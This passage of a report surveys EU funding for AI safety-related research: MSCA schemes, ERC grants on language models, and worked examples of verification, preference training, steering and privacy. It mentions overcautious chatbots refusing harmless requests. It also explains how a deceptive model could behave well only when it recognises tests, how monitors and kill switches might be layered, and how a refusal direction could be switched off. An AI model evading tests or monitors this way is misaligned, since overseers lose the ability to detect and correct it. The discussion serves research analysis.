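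Explanation is more useful here. A faithful account of why the robot scores so well would mention the covered camera. But methods such as LORE use only the answers a model gives to test inputs, and Günther and colleagues cite research showing that developers can build models whose explanations always look harmless. A system that behaved well whenever someone examined it would also look harmless. Methods that look inside the network, as ADIX does, are harder to fool this way, and much of the field was moving toward them by 2023 and 2024. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of the papers they counted dealt with concepts inside models, 19% with models' internal mechanisms, and 18% with the importance of inputs, which LIME and SHAP measure.

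## Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and doctoral networks, 2014 to 2026

The ERC grants described so far went to scientists who lead a research group or are ready to start one. The MSCA fund doctoral candidates and postdocs, who do much of the daily work in such groups. Between 2014 and 2020 the programme supported 65,000 researchers and more than 1,000 doctoral networks, according to the European Commission. It now supports around 8,000 researchers a year, according to the Commission's *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026).

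Applicants can pick any subject, but they have to move to another country. Under the mobility rule, fellows and doctoral candidates can have spent at most twelve months of the previous three years in the host country. A student who has just finished a two-year master's degree in Munich therefore can't take an MSCA doctoral place in Germany, but could take one in Paris. The rule is meant to help people pick up new skills by moving. In a small field, however, students may have to leave a supervisor who is one of the few people able to oversee a thesis on, say, verifying language models. Because the rule is based on residence, not nationality, researchers can use a fellowship to go home after some years abroad.

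### What the money buys

The table gives the 2026 rates. Those for Doctoral Networks come from the November 2025 draft of the rules.

| Per researcher and month | Postdoctoral Fellowship | Doctoral Network |
|---|---|---|
| Living allowance | €6,350 | €4,250 |
| Mobility allowance | €710 | €710 |
| Research, training and networking | €1,000 | €1,600 |
| Management and indirect costs | €650 | €1,200 |
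| Total | €8,710 | €7,760 |

Researchers with a family get €660 more. The living allowance has to cover tax and the employer's social security contributions, so take-home pay is much lower.

After a fellowship of up to two years in Europe, fellows can add up to six months outside academia, for example at an AI company, which would bring the total for 30 months to about €261,000. Arfi explains that Global Fellowships let European nationals and long-term residents spend one to two years in a country outside the programme, such as the United States. These fellows must then spend a year at a host in Europe.

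A Doctoral Network needs at least three organisations in three different countries. It can fund up to 540 person-months, or 15 candidates for three years each, which comes to €4.19 million at the rates in the table. This is more than an ERC Advanced Grant, but it is about €279,000 per candidate, most of which is pay. The whole network gets at most €864,000 for research and training, including travel and courses.

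No country may receive more than 40% of a doctoral network's funding, so a network with 15 candidates can place about six of them in any one country. Every organisation that receives money must recruit at least one candidate. A strong group therefore can't use a network to train a dozen people in AI safety at its own institution. It has to find partners abroad who can also supervise the subject.

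The networks chosen in the 2025 call involve 2,701 organisations, including 759 for-profit companies, according to the European Commission's *MSCA awards €617.18 million for doctoral programmes*. That is about 19 organisations per network. Since 15 candidates can have at most 15 employers, several of the 19 must be partners that only train candidates or host them temporarily.

The Industrial Doctorate, one kind of network, requires candidates to spend at least half their time outside academia. This arrangement ought to suit AI research, because companies have the largest models and the computers to run them. But only 5 of the 141 networks chosen in the 2025 call were Industrial Doctorates, according to NKS MSC's *Doctoral Networks 2025*.

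Doctoral Networks are also slow. Applicants to the 2026 call submitted their research plans by November 2026, and the first projects should start in September 2027. A network has four years to recruit its candidates and give them three years of work, so the last theses from those plans will appear around September 2031. This schedule is fine for a theorem about neural networks but awkward for a study of how a particular language model behaves, since companies will have replaced the model several times by then.

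The one exception to the free choice of topic in the 2026 call is an extra €30 million for networks on the use of AI in science, known as RAISE Doctoral Networks, according to the European Commission. Reviewers judge them by the same criteria as the other networks. The money would fund about seven networks, but one on making AI safe would have difficulty qualifying because the money is for scientists who use AI.

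### Calculating how often a property holds

Paolo Morettin won a Postdoctoral Fellowship in the 2022 call for PFV-4-PTAI, a project hosted in Trento, Italy. Its objective, as listed on CORDIS, is to certify that AI systems meet requirements such as fairness or safety standards, which makes it directly relevant to safety. It uses weighted model integration, which computes the probability that a logical statement is true when some of its variables are continuous.

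Suppose a classifier takes a number *x*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" if *x* is above 0.3. The probability that it outputs "yes" and *x* is below 0.5 is 0.2, the length of the interval from 0.3 to 0.5.

In general, a statement φ can involve real numbers *x* and true-or-false variables *b*. A weight function *w* gives the probability density of each combination. Then

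P(φ) = Σ ∫ *w*(*x*, *b*) d*x*,

where the sum runs over all the values of *b*, and the integral covers only those *x* for which φ is true. A program finds the regions where φ is true, integrates *w* over each and adds up the results.

The true-or-false variables let engineers check a model as part of a larger system, which is one of the project's aims. For example, a "yes" might set off a siren that works 90% of the time, with *b* representing whether the siren works. The probability that the siren sounds while *x* is below 0.5 is then 0.9 × 0.2 for a working siren plus 0.1 × 0 for a broken one, or 0.18.

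Another aim is to check many kinds of property with the same mathematics. Two examples with the same classifier show how this works:

- Robustness: a change of up to 0.05 can flip the answer only if *x* is between 0.25 and 0.35, so 10% of inputs are fragile.
- Fairness: in group A, *x* is spread evenly as before, and 70% of people get a "yes". In group B low values are more common, with density 2(1 − *x*), and only 49% get one. Group B's approval rate is 0.7 times group A's, which would break a rule that the ratio must be at least 0.8.

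Kwiatkowska's team did something similar when it calculated what fraction of a box of inputs a network handles correctly. In the braking example with the threshold at 1.3, one input in sixteen failed. That figure treats every sensor error within the limits as equally likely, but small errors are usually more common than large ones. If the two sensors err independently, and the density of each error is highest at zero and falls linearly to zero at the limits, the failure rate drops to one in 96. It drops because the failures all lie in a corner of the box where both readings are far off, which rarely happens.

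The sixfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about errors, and it matters to an engineer deciding whether the brakes are good enough. Morettin's objective is to handle arbitrarily complex distributions, but somebody still has to supply the right one. An engineer can measure it for two sensors, but nobody can write down the density of all the pictures a car might take. A second learned model could approximate that density.

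The other difficulty is model size, which also limits verifiers. Weighted model integration is generally the harder calculation because it has to measure every region of inputs where the property holds, while a verifier looking for a mistake can stop as soon as it finds one. It is best suited to small models that make important decisions, where a plain "no" from a verifier would be of little use because every realistic model fails for some input.

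The last paragraph of the objective describes Morettin as "one of the most prolific authors" in the field and states that the fellowship will broaden his expertise and improve his career prospects. This would look odd in an ERC abstract, but fellowship reviewers score the researcher's experience and career plans.

### Neural networks in power grids

Samuel Chevalier's TRUST-ML, a fellowship at the Technical University of Denmark from the 2021 call, also counts as direct because Chevalier planned to assess the neural networks used in power systems for performance, robustness and interpretability. A project that only used a neural network to run a grid would count as incidental. Wind and solar power make electricity supply harder to predict, and neural networks can quickly compute how to respond. According to the project's objective on CORDIS, emerging EU standards will require machine learning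 in safety-critical applications to be demonstrably trustworthy.

His method relies on convex optimisation. In an invented example, a town uses *d* megawatts, where *d* is between 50 and 100, and the power lines lose another *d*²/1000 on the way. The power station should produce *d* + *d*²/1000. A very simple network tells it to produce 1.15*d* − 5 instead. This is exactly right at both extremes (52.5 and 110 megawatts), so an engineer who tested only those would find nothing wrong. The error in between is

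0.15*d* − 5 − *d*²/1000,

a curve with a single peak at *d* = 75, where the station produces 0.625 megawatts too much. Convex optimisation deals with problems of this shape. When a program reaches a peak, there can't be a higher one elsewhere, so 0.625 is a guaranteed worst case.

With many neurons, the error can have many peaks, and a program searching for the highest might stop at a lower one. One remedy is to relax the problem by allowing combinations of values that the network could never produce, until only one peak remains. That peak is at least as high as the highest real one, so, as with an incomplete verifier, the method can prove that the network is safe, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that it is unsafe.

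TRUST-ML aims to provide exact guarantees, with a relaxed version for systems that keep learning while they run. It also covers groups of agents that learn by trial and error. The inputs are physical quantities such as demand, as they are in networks that advise aircraft, so the objection that pixel changes are unrealistic doesn't apply.

### Twice as many applicants

Both schemes have become much harder to win. The 2026 calls have no results yet, so the table shows estimates for them.

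| Call | Proposals | Funded | Success rate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships 2024 | 10,360 | about 1,700 | 17% | – |
| Fellowships 2025 | 17,066 | 1,610 | 9.6% | €404 million |
| Fellowships 2026 | 21,627 | about 1,700 | about 8% | €434 million |
| Networks 2025 | 1,616 | 141 | about 9% | €617 million |
| Networks 2026 | 1,939 | over 150 | about 8% | €628 million |

The European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports the results for the 2025 fellowships. For the 2026 call, its *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) projected about 1,600 awards from a budget of €399 million. Three weeks later, the EU raised the budget to €434 million, which should pay for about a hundred more. No EU research call has drawn more proposals. At least three experts will review each proposal, writing about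 65,000 reports in total, and more than nine in ten applicants will not receive a fellowship.

The figures for networks come from MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026), except for the 141 funded in the 2025 call, which that article puts at 150. The difference may be due to reserve-list projects that were funded later. Of the 1,939 new proposals, 74 are for Industrial Doctorates, according to The Brussels Times' *Near 2000 bids vie for €628 million EU boost for doctoral networks* (2026).

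Each panel's budget depends on its share of the proposals, so an applicant in AI safety has roughly the same chance of success as a chemist. That chance nearly halved in one year. Many postdocs now consider the fellowships too competitive, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026).

A fellowship applicant who scores below 80% can't reapply with the same host the following year. One who scores 85% or more but isn't funded gets a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, which may help them find money elsewhere.

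### Where the researchers went

Fellows and doctoral candidates must fill in a questionnaire when they finish and another two years later. The European Commission's *End-of-fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni* (2025) reports the answers of participants in projects funded between 2014 and 2020. Two years after finishing, 87% were employed and 7% were unemployed. About 72% of those with jobs worked in academia.

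Of those who left academia straight after their fellowships, 43% worked for large companies and 26% for small and medium-sized ones, or about 12% and 7% of everyone with a job. Private non-profit organisations, which would probably include many independent AI safety groups, employed about 3%, and public administration, which would include a government's AI safety institute, employed about 2%.

These percentages cover all fields, from history to chemistry, and the survey sorts employers only by type, so an AI company and a drug maker both count as large companies. The share of machine learning researchers who went to AI companies is probably well above 12%, because those companies hire so many of them, but the survey has no separate figure for it.

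Job security gives new PhDs who want to work on AI safety a strong reason to leave universities. Two years after finishing, only 13% of the former doctoral candidates who worked in academia had permanent contracts, compared with 43% of the more experienced researchers. In large companies, 82% of former fellows had one. Most former fellows stayed in Europe, with 69% in the EU, 11% in the United Kingdom and 7% in other associated countries.

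A newer study by the European Research Executive Agency, which runs the scheme, compares MSCA doctorates with others, using data from about 6,800 doctoral candidates and supervisors. According to MSCA-GLOPOL's *REA publishes new findings on the added value of MSCA Doctoral Networks* (2026), about 90% of MSCA graduates had a job within a year of the PhD, and they were 3.5 times more likely than their peers to work outside academia.

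The figure of 3.5 needs some caution. If 28% of MSCA graduates work outside academia, as in the earlier survey, it implies that only about 8% of their peers do. That is very low for people with doctorates, so most of the peers who answered may still have been at universities. People who choose a doctorate with company placements may also have been more interested in industry to begin with.

Eight in ten supervisors in the study said their research project would not have been possible without MSCA funding. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is more plausible for a doctoral project, which can't start until someone pays the candidate, than for a large research group with several other funders.

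## 2023 to 2026: grants on language models and alignment

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. After further training, it can answer questions, write programs and give advice on almost anything. Nobody has an exact definition of a good answer, so developers rely mostly on people's judgements of the model's answers, which is the best-known alignment technique.

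ERC grants on language models have begun to use "alignment" in their titles, though at first not in the safety sense. Mariya Toneva of the Max Planck Society won a 2025 Starting Grant for BrainAlign, on "brain-aligned" language models for neuroscience, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators selected for funding* (2025). Ilija Bogunovic's AlgoAlign at the University of Basel, in full "Beyond One-Size-Fits-All: Efficient Algorithms for Pluralistic Large Language Model Alignment", uses the word in the safety sense. This PE6 panel grant appears among the additional winners of 18 November 2026 in the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026).

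The table shows the seven grants that matter most here, all of them Starting Grants.

| Project | Principal Investigator | Call or start | Subject | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainYourself | Isabelle Augenstein, Copenhagen | Began 2023 | Fact-checking with explanations | Adjacent |
| Control-LM | Yonatan Belinkov, Technion | 2024 call | Understanding and steering models from the inside | Direct |
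| AGI-Safety | Yisroel Mirsky, Ben-Gurion University | 2025 call | Layers of protection for very capable AI | Direct |
| Privacy4FMs | Franziska Boenisch, CISPA | 2025 call | Keeping training data private | Adjacent |
| RESPECT-LM | Antoine Bosselut, EPFL | 2025 call | Carrying abilities from one language to another | Adjacent |
| AlgoAlign | Ilija Bogunovic, Basel | 2026 call | Serving users who disagree | Direct |
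| DataProvenance4GenAI | Adam Dziedzic, CISPA | 2026 call | Where data and generated content come from | Adjacent |

### How a model learns from preferences

People find it hard to score an answer on a scale but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer. The standard method has three steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score *r*, so that its scores predict people's choices.
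3. They train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

The usual formula for the second step is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting reward has *r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model that maximises this reward always gives A, so the 40% who prefer B never get it.

In practice, engineers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because reward scores are unreliable for text unlike anything people have compared. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often, and β is the weight of the penalty. With the standard penalty, the best strategy is to give A over B at odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 they are about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. The third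 step nearly eliminated the minority's answer, even though the reward model had recorded the minority correctly.

However, the reward model loses some information. A gap of 0.41 could mean that six users in ten always want A, or that every user wants A six times in ten. Both cases produce the same gap, even though they require different chatbots.

A third answer can even reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and engineers collect equally many comparisons of each pair. Although 60% of users prefer A to B, everybody prefers B to C, and those unanimous wins raise B's fitted reward above A's by about 0.30. This may be reasonable, since B is nobody's last choice, but nobody chose it on purpose, and A would have scored higher than B if the engineers had left out C.

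### Serving users who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models for people whose values or tastes differ. AlgoAlign's title fits most of the known approaches.

One option is to give A and B in the same proportions as people prefer them. This satisfies fewer users than always giving A, although it sounds fair. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, the majority gets its answer 60% of the time and the minority 40%, so 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users are satisfied overall. Always giving A would satisfy 60%.

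Another approach is to protect whichever group does worst. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to a 60% majority and 0 to the minority, B is worth the reverse, and a compromise answer is worth 0.55 to everyone. A has the highest average value, 0.6. An algorithm that maximizes the value for the worst-off group picks the compromise, because no mixture of A and B can give both groups more than 0.5. This approach protects minorities, but a very small group with unusual tastes could make the answers worse for everybody else.

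The most obvious approach is to learn what each user wants, but this can take a lot of data, which is why the word "efficient" in the title matters. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B, engineers can estimate the 60% to within about one percentage point. If they divide the same data among 100 groups, each group has 100 comparisons and a margin of error of about ten points, which barely rules out an even split. Collecting a hundred times more data would be expensive, but engineers can get by with less if they assume that people differ in only a few ways. If mixtures of five reward functions can describe everyone's preferences, engineers can learn the five functions from all the data together and then need only five numbers for each new user.

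All of these approaches treat disagreement as a difference in taste, but some of it is error. If 60% of users prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the fitted reward for the wrong answer is higher by the same 0.41. Personalisation would then give those users the wrong answers they prefer. The comparisons alone can't show which questions have a right answer, so somebody has to decide.

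AlgoAlign is directly relevant to safety, since alignment is its stated aim. It has no results yet because the award is less than three weeks old. The project studies whose preferences a model should serve, which is a different problem from whether the model will reliably serve them.

### Steering a model from the inside

Belinkov's Control-LM starts with the internal workings of language models. Preference training, by contrast, changes a model's behaviour without revealing how the model produces it. Technion (2024) announced the award, made in a round where 11% of applicants succeeded. The objective on CORDIS lists four tasks: find out how models store and recall information, and how to repair it; do the same for reasoning, including problems that alignment training has caused; study how training produces these mechanisms; and build a standard benchmark for the field.

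A common technique for the first task is to copy a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, from one run of a model into another. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 95%, compared with 1% given "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, replacing one layer's activations with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 60%, the copied activations have restored 59 of the 94 missing percentage points, so that layer probably carries much of the information about the location. If the probability stays at 1%, the researcher tries another layer.

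Once researchers know where a model represents something, they can try to change it. Cheng and Amo Alonso, who were not working on Belinkov's grant, assume in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (2024) that a model represents concepts linearly. Generating text then traces a path through the model's activation space, and control theory can keep that path away from unwanted regions.

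In a tiny example, the activations are *h* = (2, 1), and a score for rudeness is *w* · *h* with *w* = (3, 4). The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and the limit is 5. The smallest change that brings it down to the limit is

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h* − 5) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Here ‖*w*‖² is 25, so the change is one fifth of *w*, or (0.6, 0.8). The new activations are (1.4, 0.2), and the score is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. This takes very little computing, and the score will certainly stay within the limit.

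But the guarantee covers only the score, so if *w* measures swearing more than rudeness, the model can still be rude without swearing. Proofs about image classifiers had a similar weakness, because the property researchers could prove was only a substitute for the one they wanted.

Alignment training often makes chatbots refuse harmless requests, and steering might fix this. A chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. If one direction in the activations controls refusal, an engineer could weaken it for harmless questions. An attacker with a copy of the model could also use that direction to switch refusals off altogether.

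The benchmark may turn out to be the most valuable part of the project. Tests of ordinary explanations can contradict one another. A common test is even more necessary for methods for examining a model's internals, because few people can check their results by eye.

Control-LM is directly relevant to safety because it aims at "safe" control of models. Before the ERC funded this line of work, Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, had already given Belinkov and David Bau money for "interpretable control" of AI, according to Technion's *Open Philanthropy Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023).

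### When safety training stays in English

Bosselut's RESPECT-LM is about cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it learned in another. The aim is to develop algorithms that help AI understand questions in any language, according to EPFL's *IC Lab wins prestigious ERC Starting Grant*. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most have no written content to train a model on, so developers have to rely on transfer for those languages.

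This is mainly a question of who benefits from AI, but it also affects safety, because a model's knowledge and caution may transfer between languages at different rates. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and gives a working answer to 90% of those it accepts. About 0.9% of dangerous requests then succeed. In a less common language, the same model might refuse only 60% and give a working answer to 70% of the rest. Then 28% succeed, about thirty times the English rate, even though the model is less capable in that language.

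A theory of transfer could help developers predict such gaps without testing thousands of languages, so RESPECT-LM counts as adjacent. It is a borderline case because its stated purpose is to make models more useful.

### Checking facts and showing the reasons

Augenstein's ExplainYourself is further along than the other six. It started on 1 September 2023, according to CopeNLU (2023), Augenstein's research group. The project studies programs that judge whether a claim is true and explain how they reached the verdict. An earlier ERC project, AVeriTeC, also checked claims against evidence. According to AVeriTeC's objective on CORDIS, the evidence can be useful even if the overall verdict is wrong.

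Most explanations highlight words in the evidence. Suppose the claim is that a city's unemployment rate halved between 2019 and 2024, and one document gives 8% for 2019 while another gives 4.2% for 2024. Highlighting both numbers shows which evidence the model used, but a reader also needs to know that the model compared them and treated a fall of 47.5% as close enough to half. In 2023 the group published a paper on explaining interactions between pieces of text. In 2025 the group and researchers from elsewhere published FLARE, a method for "faithful logic-aided reasoning".

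CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking*, which covers the work up to February 2026, reports that models struggle when the evidence conflicts with what they learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that one person is mayor, while a newer document names another. The team built datasets to measure such conflicts.

A researcher can test whether a model is using the document or its memory by editing the document to name a third person. If the answer doesn't change, the model is relying on memory, and an explanation that cites the document is false. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this problem, because an explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right.

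The team also asked professional fact-checkers what they need. The fact-checkers already use a variety of AI tools, but these tools don't show their reasoning or how certain they are about each part of it. The report doesn't resolve how to make models use the right kind of knowledge in each situation, or what users other than fact-checkers want.

ExplainYourself is a fact-checking project, but it is related to alignment because anyone supervising a language model by reading its stated reasons needs to know whether those reasons are true.

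### What went into the model, and what comes out

CISPA, a German research centre for information security, hosts two of the seven grants. Dziedzic and Boenisch jointly supervise doctoral candidates in its SprintML lab, according to the website of Marek, one of the candidates.

Dziedzic's subject, data provenance, covers which data a model was trained on and whether a model generated a given text or image. Both are problems of statistical detection. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than new text, but the difference is too small to detect in a single article. Suppose training on a document improves the model's score on it by 0.1 standard deviations on average. A publisher could compare 2,500 published articles with 2,500 that it never released. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.028, so a gap of 0.1 would be 3.5 standard errors, which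 is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison fails if the unreleased articles are newer or less polished, since that alone might make the model predict them worse.

Developers can add a watermark to a model's output. At each step, a secret key determines which half of the possible words are "green", and the model slightly favours those. In 200 words written by a person, about 100 would be green, give or take 7. If 140 are green, the text almost certainly came from the model. But paraphrasing the text can remove much of the signal.

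DataProvenance4GenAI is on the same November list as AlgoAlign and is also too new to have results. Its title does not mention safety, but the project is related because data provenance tests could show that a model was trained on a safety benchmark, which would make a good score on that benchmark worthless.

In Privacy4FMs, Boenisch is trying to stop models from revealing their training data. The grant is worth about €1.5 million over five years, according to CISPA's *Privacy4FMS*. Developers first train foundation models, which include language models and image generators, on enormous collections of data and then adapt them with smaller, specialised sets. Data from either stage can leak, and according to the objective on CORDIS, no formal guarantee yet covers both together.

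Such guarantees usually take the form of differential privacy. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A training method *M* has privacy level ε if, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*).

A small ε means that the record makes little difference to the model. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the record was in the data can be at most 73% sure after studying the model if ε is 1, and at most 95% sure if ε is 3. The ε values of separate stages add up, so someone whose record is used in a first stage with ε = 1 and a second with ε = 2 has only the weaker guarantee of ε = 3.

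Boenisch's main idea is to give records different levels of protection, because the two datasets depend on each other in complicated ways. For example, a patient whose letters are in a hospital's data may also have described the illness on a public forum. A single level would either protect this patient too little or add unnecessary noise for everyone else, which makes the model worse. According to CISPA, Boenisch wants to protect privacy in the first stage without the large quality losses of earlier methods.

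The project will also develop audits that use attacks to test privacy guarantees. If an attack correctly identifies 30% of the records that were in the data and wrongly flags 3% of those that were not, then ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.03), or about 2.3, and a developer's claim that ε = 1 is false. A failed attack doesn't confirm the claim, because a better one might succeed. Boenisch plans to connect the success rates of attacks to privacy risks under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so that regulators can use the results.

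Privacy4FMs is adjacent to safety research, or directly relevant if a leak of personal data counts as a safety failure. The ERC also awarded €150,000 for PersonalAI, a project to run private language models on people's own devices, according to ISTA's *ERC Grant to Bring Privacy to LLMs on Your Phone* (2026). This grant helps researchers bring existing technology to market, and its safety value is incidental.

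### A grant with safety in its name

Mirsky's AGI-Safety has the most explicit safety title of the seven. Its objective on CORDIS defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. The objective describes the arrival of such systems as "imminent" and current protections, including alignment training, as only a first line of defence.

Mirsky, whose approach comes from cybersecurity, wants to add two more. Active mechanisms would detect and correct harmful reasoning while the system is running. Reactive ones, such as kill switches, would contain or stop the system if everything else failed. The project will also look for ways to make these mechanisms impossible to alter.

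Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten, and the misses are independent, only one action in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through. A system capable enough to hide its intentions during training might also hide them from a monitor, so the assumption of independence most needs testing. The active layer also depends on the system's visible reasoning reflecting what it is really doing. Augenstein's team studies this problem, known as faithfulness.

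The objective cites preliminary data showing that the mechanisms are feasible and could outperform existing approaches, but it gives no figures. The project clearly addresses safety directly. Unlike most of the other grants, which try to make models behave better, it plans for the possibility that alignment fails.

### Other recent grants

The ERC has funded more work on language models that could help safety without aiming at it. Its main list of 2026 Starting Grants, from September, includes three such projects. Ryan Cotterell's CoGenT studies what transformers compute and how they generalise. Michael Hahn's REALM aims to develop foundations for reliable reasoning by language models. Haggai Maron's GDLNeuralArt treats the weights and internal representations of trained networks as data for other networks to learn from. This approach might one day help detect models that someone has tampered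 with.

Lucie Flek's LLMpathy, a €1.5 million Starting Grant from 2025, studies social intelligence. According to the Lamarr Institute's *ERC Starting Grant for Lamarr-Chair Lucie Flek*, chatbots increasingly act as advisers and conversation partners in difficult situations. The project's aim is only incidentally related to safety, although a model that understands people well could manipulate them as well as comfort them.

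Grants for more senior researchers are mostly further from safety. The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) includes Paolo Papotti's GENESIS, which combines language models with logic to handle databases. Alessandro Lenci's CLIMB uses language models to study how people acquire and process language, according to CoLing Lab's *ERC CLIMB*. Both projects are incidental to safety. The Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025) includes two adjacent projects, Christos Tzamos's COMFORMAL, on the computational foundations of reliable machine learning, and Gergely Neu's AUQuant, on measuring uncertainty. Both subjects apply to language models, though neither project's title mentions them.

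### Problems without a grant

None of the 2025 and 2026 Starting Grant titles in the physical sciences and engineering mentions deception by models, oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, or tests for dangerous capabilities. A project can cover more than its title suggests, and a social scientist or one of the 48 teams in the European Research Council's *Synergy Grants 2026* (2026) could be working on these problems. Mirsky's project is the only one whose stated aims come close to deception and oversight.

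Deception is hard to study with ordinary tests because a deceptive model may behave differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in a hundred. If it behaves the same way in tests, an evaluator should see about ten failures in 1,000 tests. If it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, the expected number falls to 0.5, with a 61% chance of seeing none. Running ten times as many tests would cut that chance to under 1%, but no number of tests would expose a model that recognised all of them. Control-LM might help indirectly, since a method for reading a model's internal state could detect a lie that its answers don't reveal.

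*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research plan, in which oversight is one of the central problems. Learning from preferences works only if people can tell which answer is better. When a model writes a long proof or a large program, the people comparing answers may choose the more convincing one. If they do, the reward model learns to score persuasive answers highly, and further training makes the language model more persuasive. A proposed remedy is to have a second model point out errors, so that a person has to check only the disputed step. This works if errors are easier to recognise than to find, which is plausible for mathematics but less so for political advice.

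Jiarui Gan's ASPAC, a 2025 Starting Grant at Oxford on "principal-agent coordination", may have the ERC title closest to alignment, though it comes from outside the study of language models. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different interests and often better information, as when a patient relies on a surgeon. Economists look for rewards and rules that make honesty the agent's best choice. They usually assume that they know roughly what the agent wants, but with a language model, researchers would have to find that out.

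## 2025 and 2026: more applicants, new rules and how panels judge alignment proposals

The 2026 Starting Grant call drew 4,807 applications, 22.4% more than the year before. In September 2026 the ERC announced that 421 applicants, about 8.8%, had won and would share €705 million. The same number of awards would have given the previous year's roughly 3,930 applicants a success rate of 10.7%. The additional winners announced in November, including AlgoAlign's Bogunovic, raise the final 2026 rate slightly. In the 2025 Consolidator call, 349 applicants won, or 11.3%.

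The ERC's success rate has been lower in the past. Its first call, for Starting Grants in 2007, drew 9,167 applications and produced 299 grants, a success rate of 3.4% among the proposals that reviewers assessed. *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures*, by ERC president Maria Leptin (2025), gives these figures.

The next Starting Grant round will probably be harder than the last. The ERC expects to award 373 grants in the 2027 call, whose deadline was in October 2026. If applications stayed at 4,807, the success rate would be 7.8%, and if they rose by another 22.4%, it would be 6.3%. The odds are better for ERC Plus, even though it is the most exclusive grant. Its first call received 198 proposals, according to the ERC, for about 30 grants, so about 15% should succeed. The ERC had warned that competition would be very stiff, which presumably deterred most potential applicants.

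Nobody outside the ERC seems to know why applications are rising so fast. In *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (2026), the Association of ERC Grantees (AERG) asks the ERC to share whatever it has found out. The association complains that the budget is too small, and it also says that European institutions have partly outsourced the evaluation of researchers to the ERC. If universities treat an ERC grant as proof of quality when they hire and promote, scientists have a reason to apply even when they could find the money elsewhere.

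In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, Leptin (2026) told reviewers and grant holders that panels used to handle between 50 and 150 proposals each, and that some now have more than 250. Each panel can still interview at most 44 applicants, so the share who can get an interview falls from 29% with 150 applicants to 18% with 250. The ERC has added panel members, but a panel can't grow indefinitely because its members have to agree on a single ranked list through discussion.

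### The idea first, the methods later

Until the 2026 calls, panels assessed a project's feasibility at Step 1, before they had seen the part of the proposal that detailed its methods. Panel members complained that this was impossible. Leptin also objects that discussing feasibility makes panels conservative and leads them to eliminate risky projects too early.

Applicants now have to show in Part I of the proposal that the idea is worth pursuing, and in Part II that they can pursue it. Some panel members disliked the change. One objection was that "anybody can come up with an interesting and important problem", while few people can solve one. Leptin concedes that a mathematician could promise to prove a famous theorem without saying how. But applicants must still describe their general approach in Part I, and the panel must find it convincing. Only Step 2 covers the details, such as whether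 a survey asks the right questions or a ship is available for an expedition.

This ought to help alignment proposals more than most. Suppose an applicant wants to find out whether a model's internal activations reveal that it is lying. Under the old rules, a reviewer could have stopped the project at Step 1 by asking where the applicant would find a model that lies on purpose, or how a university would pay to run it. Now reviewers raise these reasonable questions when they have seven pages of methods to consult and the applicant is there to answer. A proposal to "make superhuman AI honest" with no hint of a method would still rightly fail at Step 1.

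The drawback is that Part II shrank from fourteen pages to seven. The ERC kept Part I at five pages, although some panel members thought two were enough for a ground-breaking idea. Two pages might be enough to present a new algorithm for a problem the whole panel already knows, but an applicant who first had to explain what a reward model is would have only one page left for the idea.

### Three readers instead of four

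The ERC has also cut the number of panel members who read each proposal at Step 1 from four to three, the legal minimum. Interdisciplinary or unusually complex proposals can still get more.

Readers mark each project from 1 (non-competitive) to 5 (outstanding) before the panel meets. Panels once had to discuss every proposal, but now they must discuss one only if at least one reader gives it more than 3.5, though any member can ask for an exception. The ERC checked this cut-off against 23,459 proposals from 2021 to 2024. Only 34 proposals with no mark above 3.5 had reached Step 2, and none had won a grant. Leptin expects the rule to remove about 30% of proposals from the discussion. If a panel has 40 hours for 250 proposals, that would raise the time for each one discussed from under 10 minutes to nearly 14.

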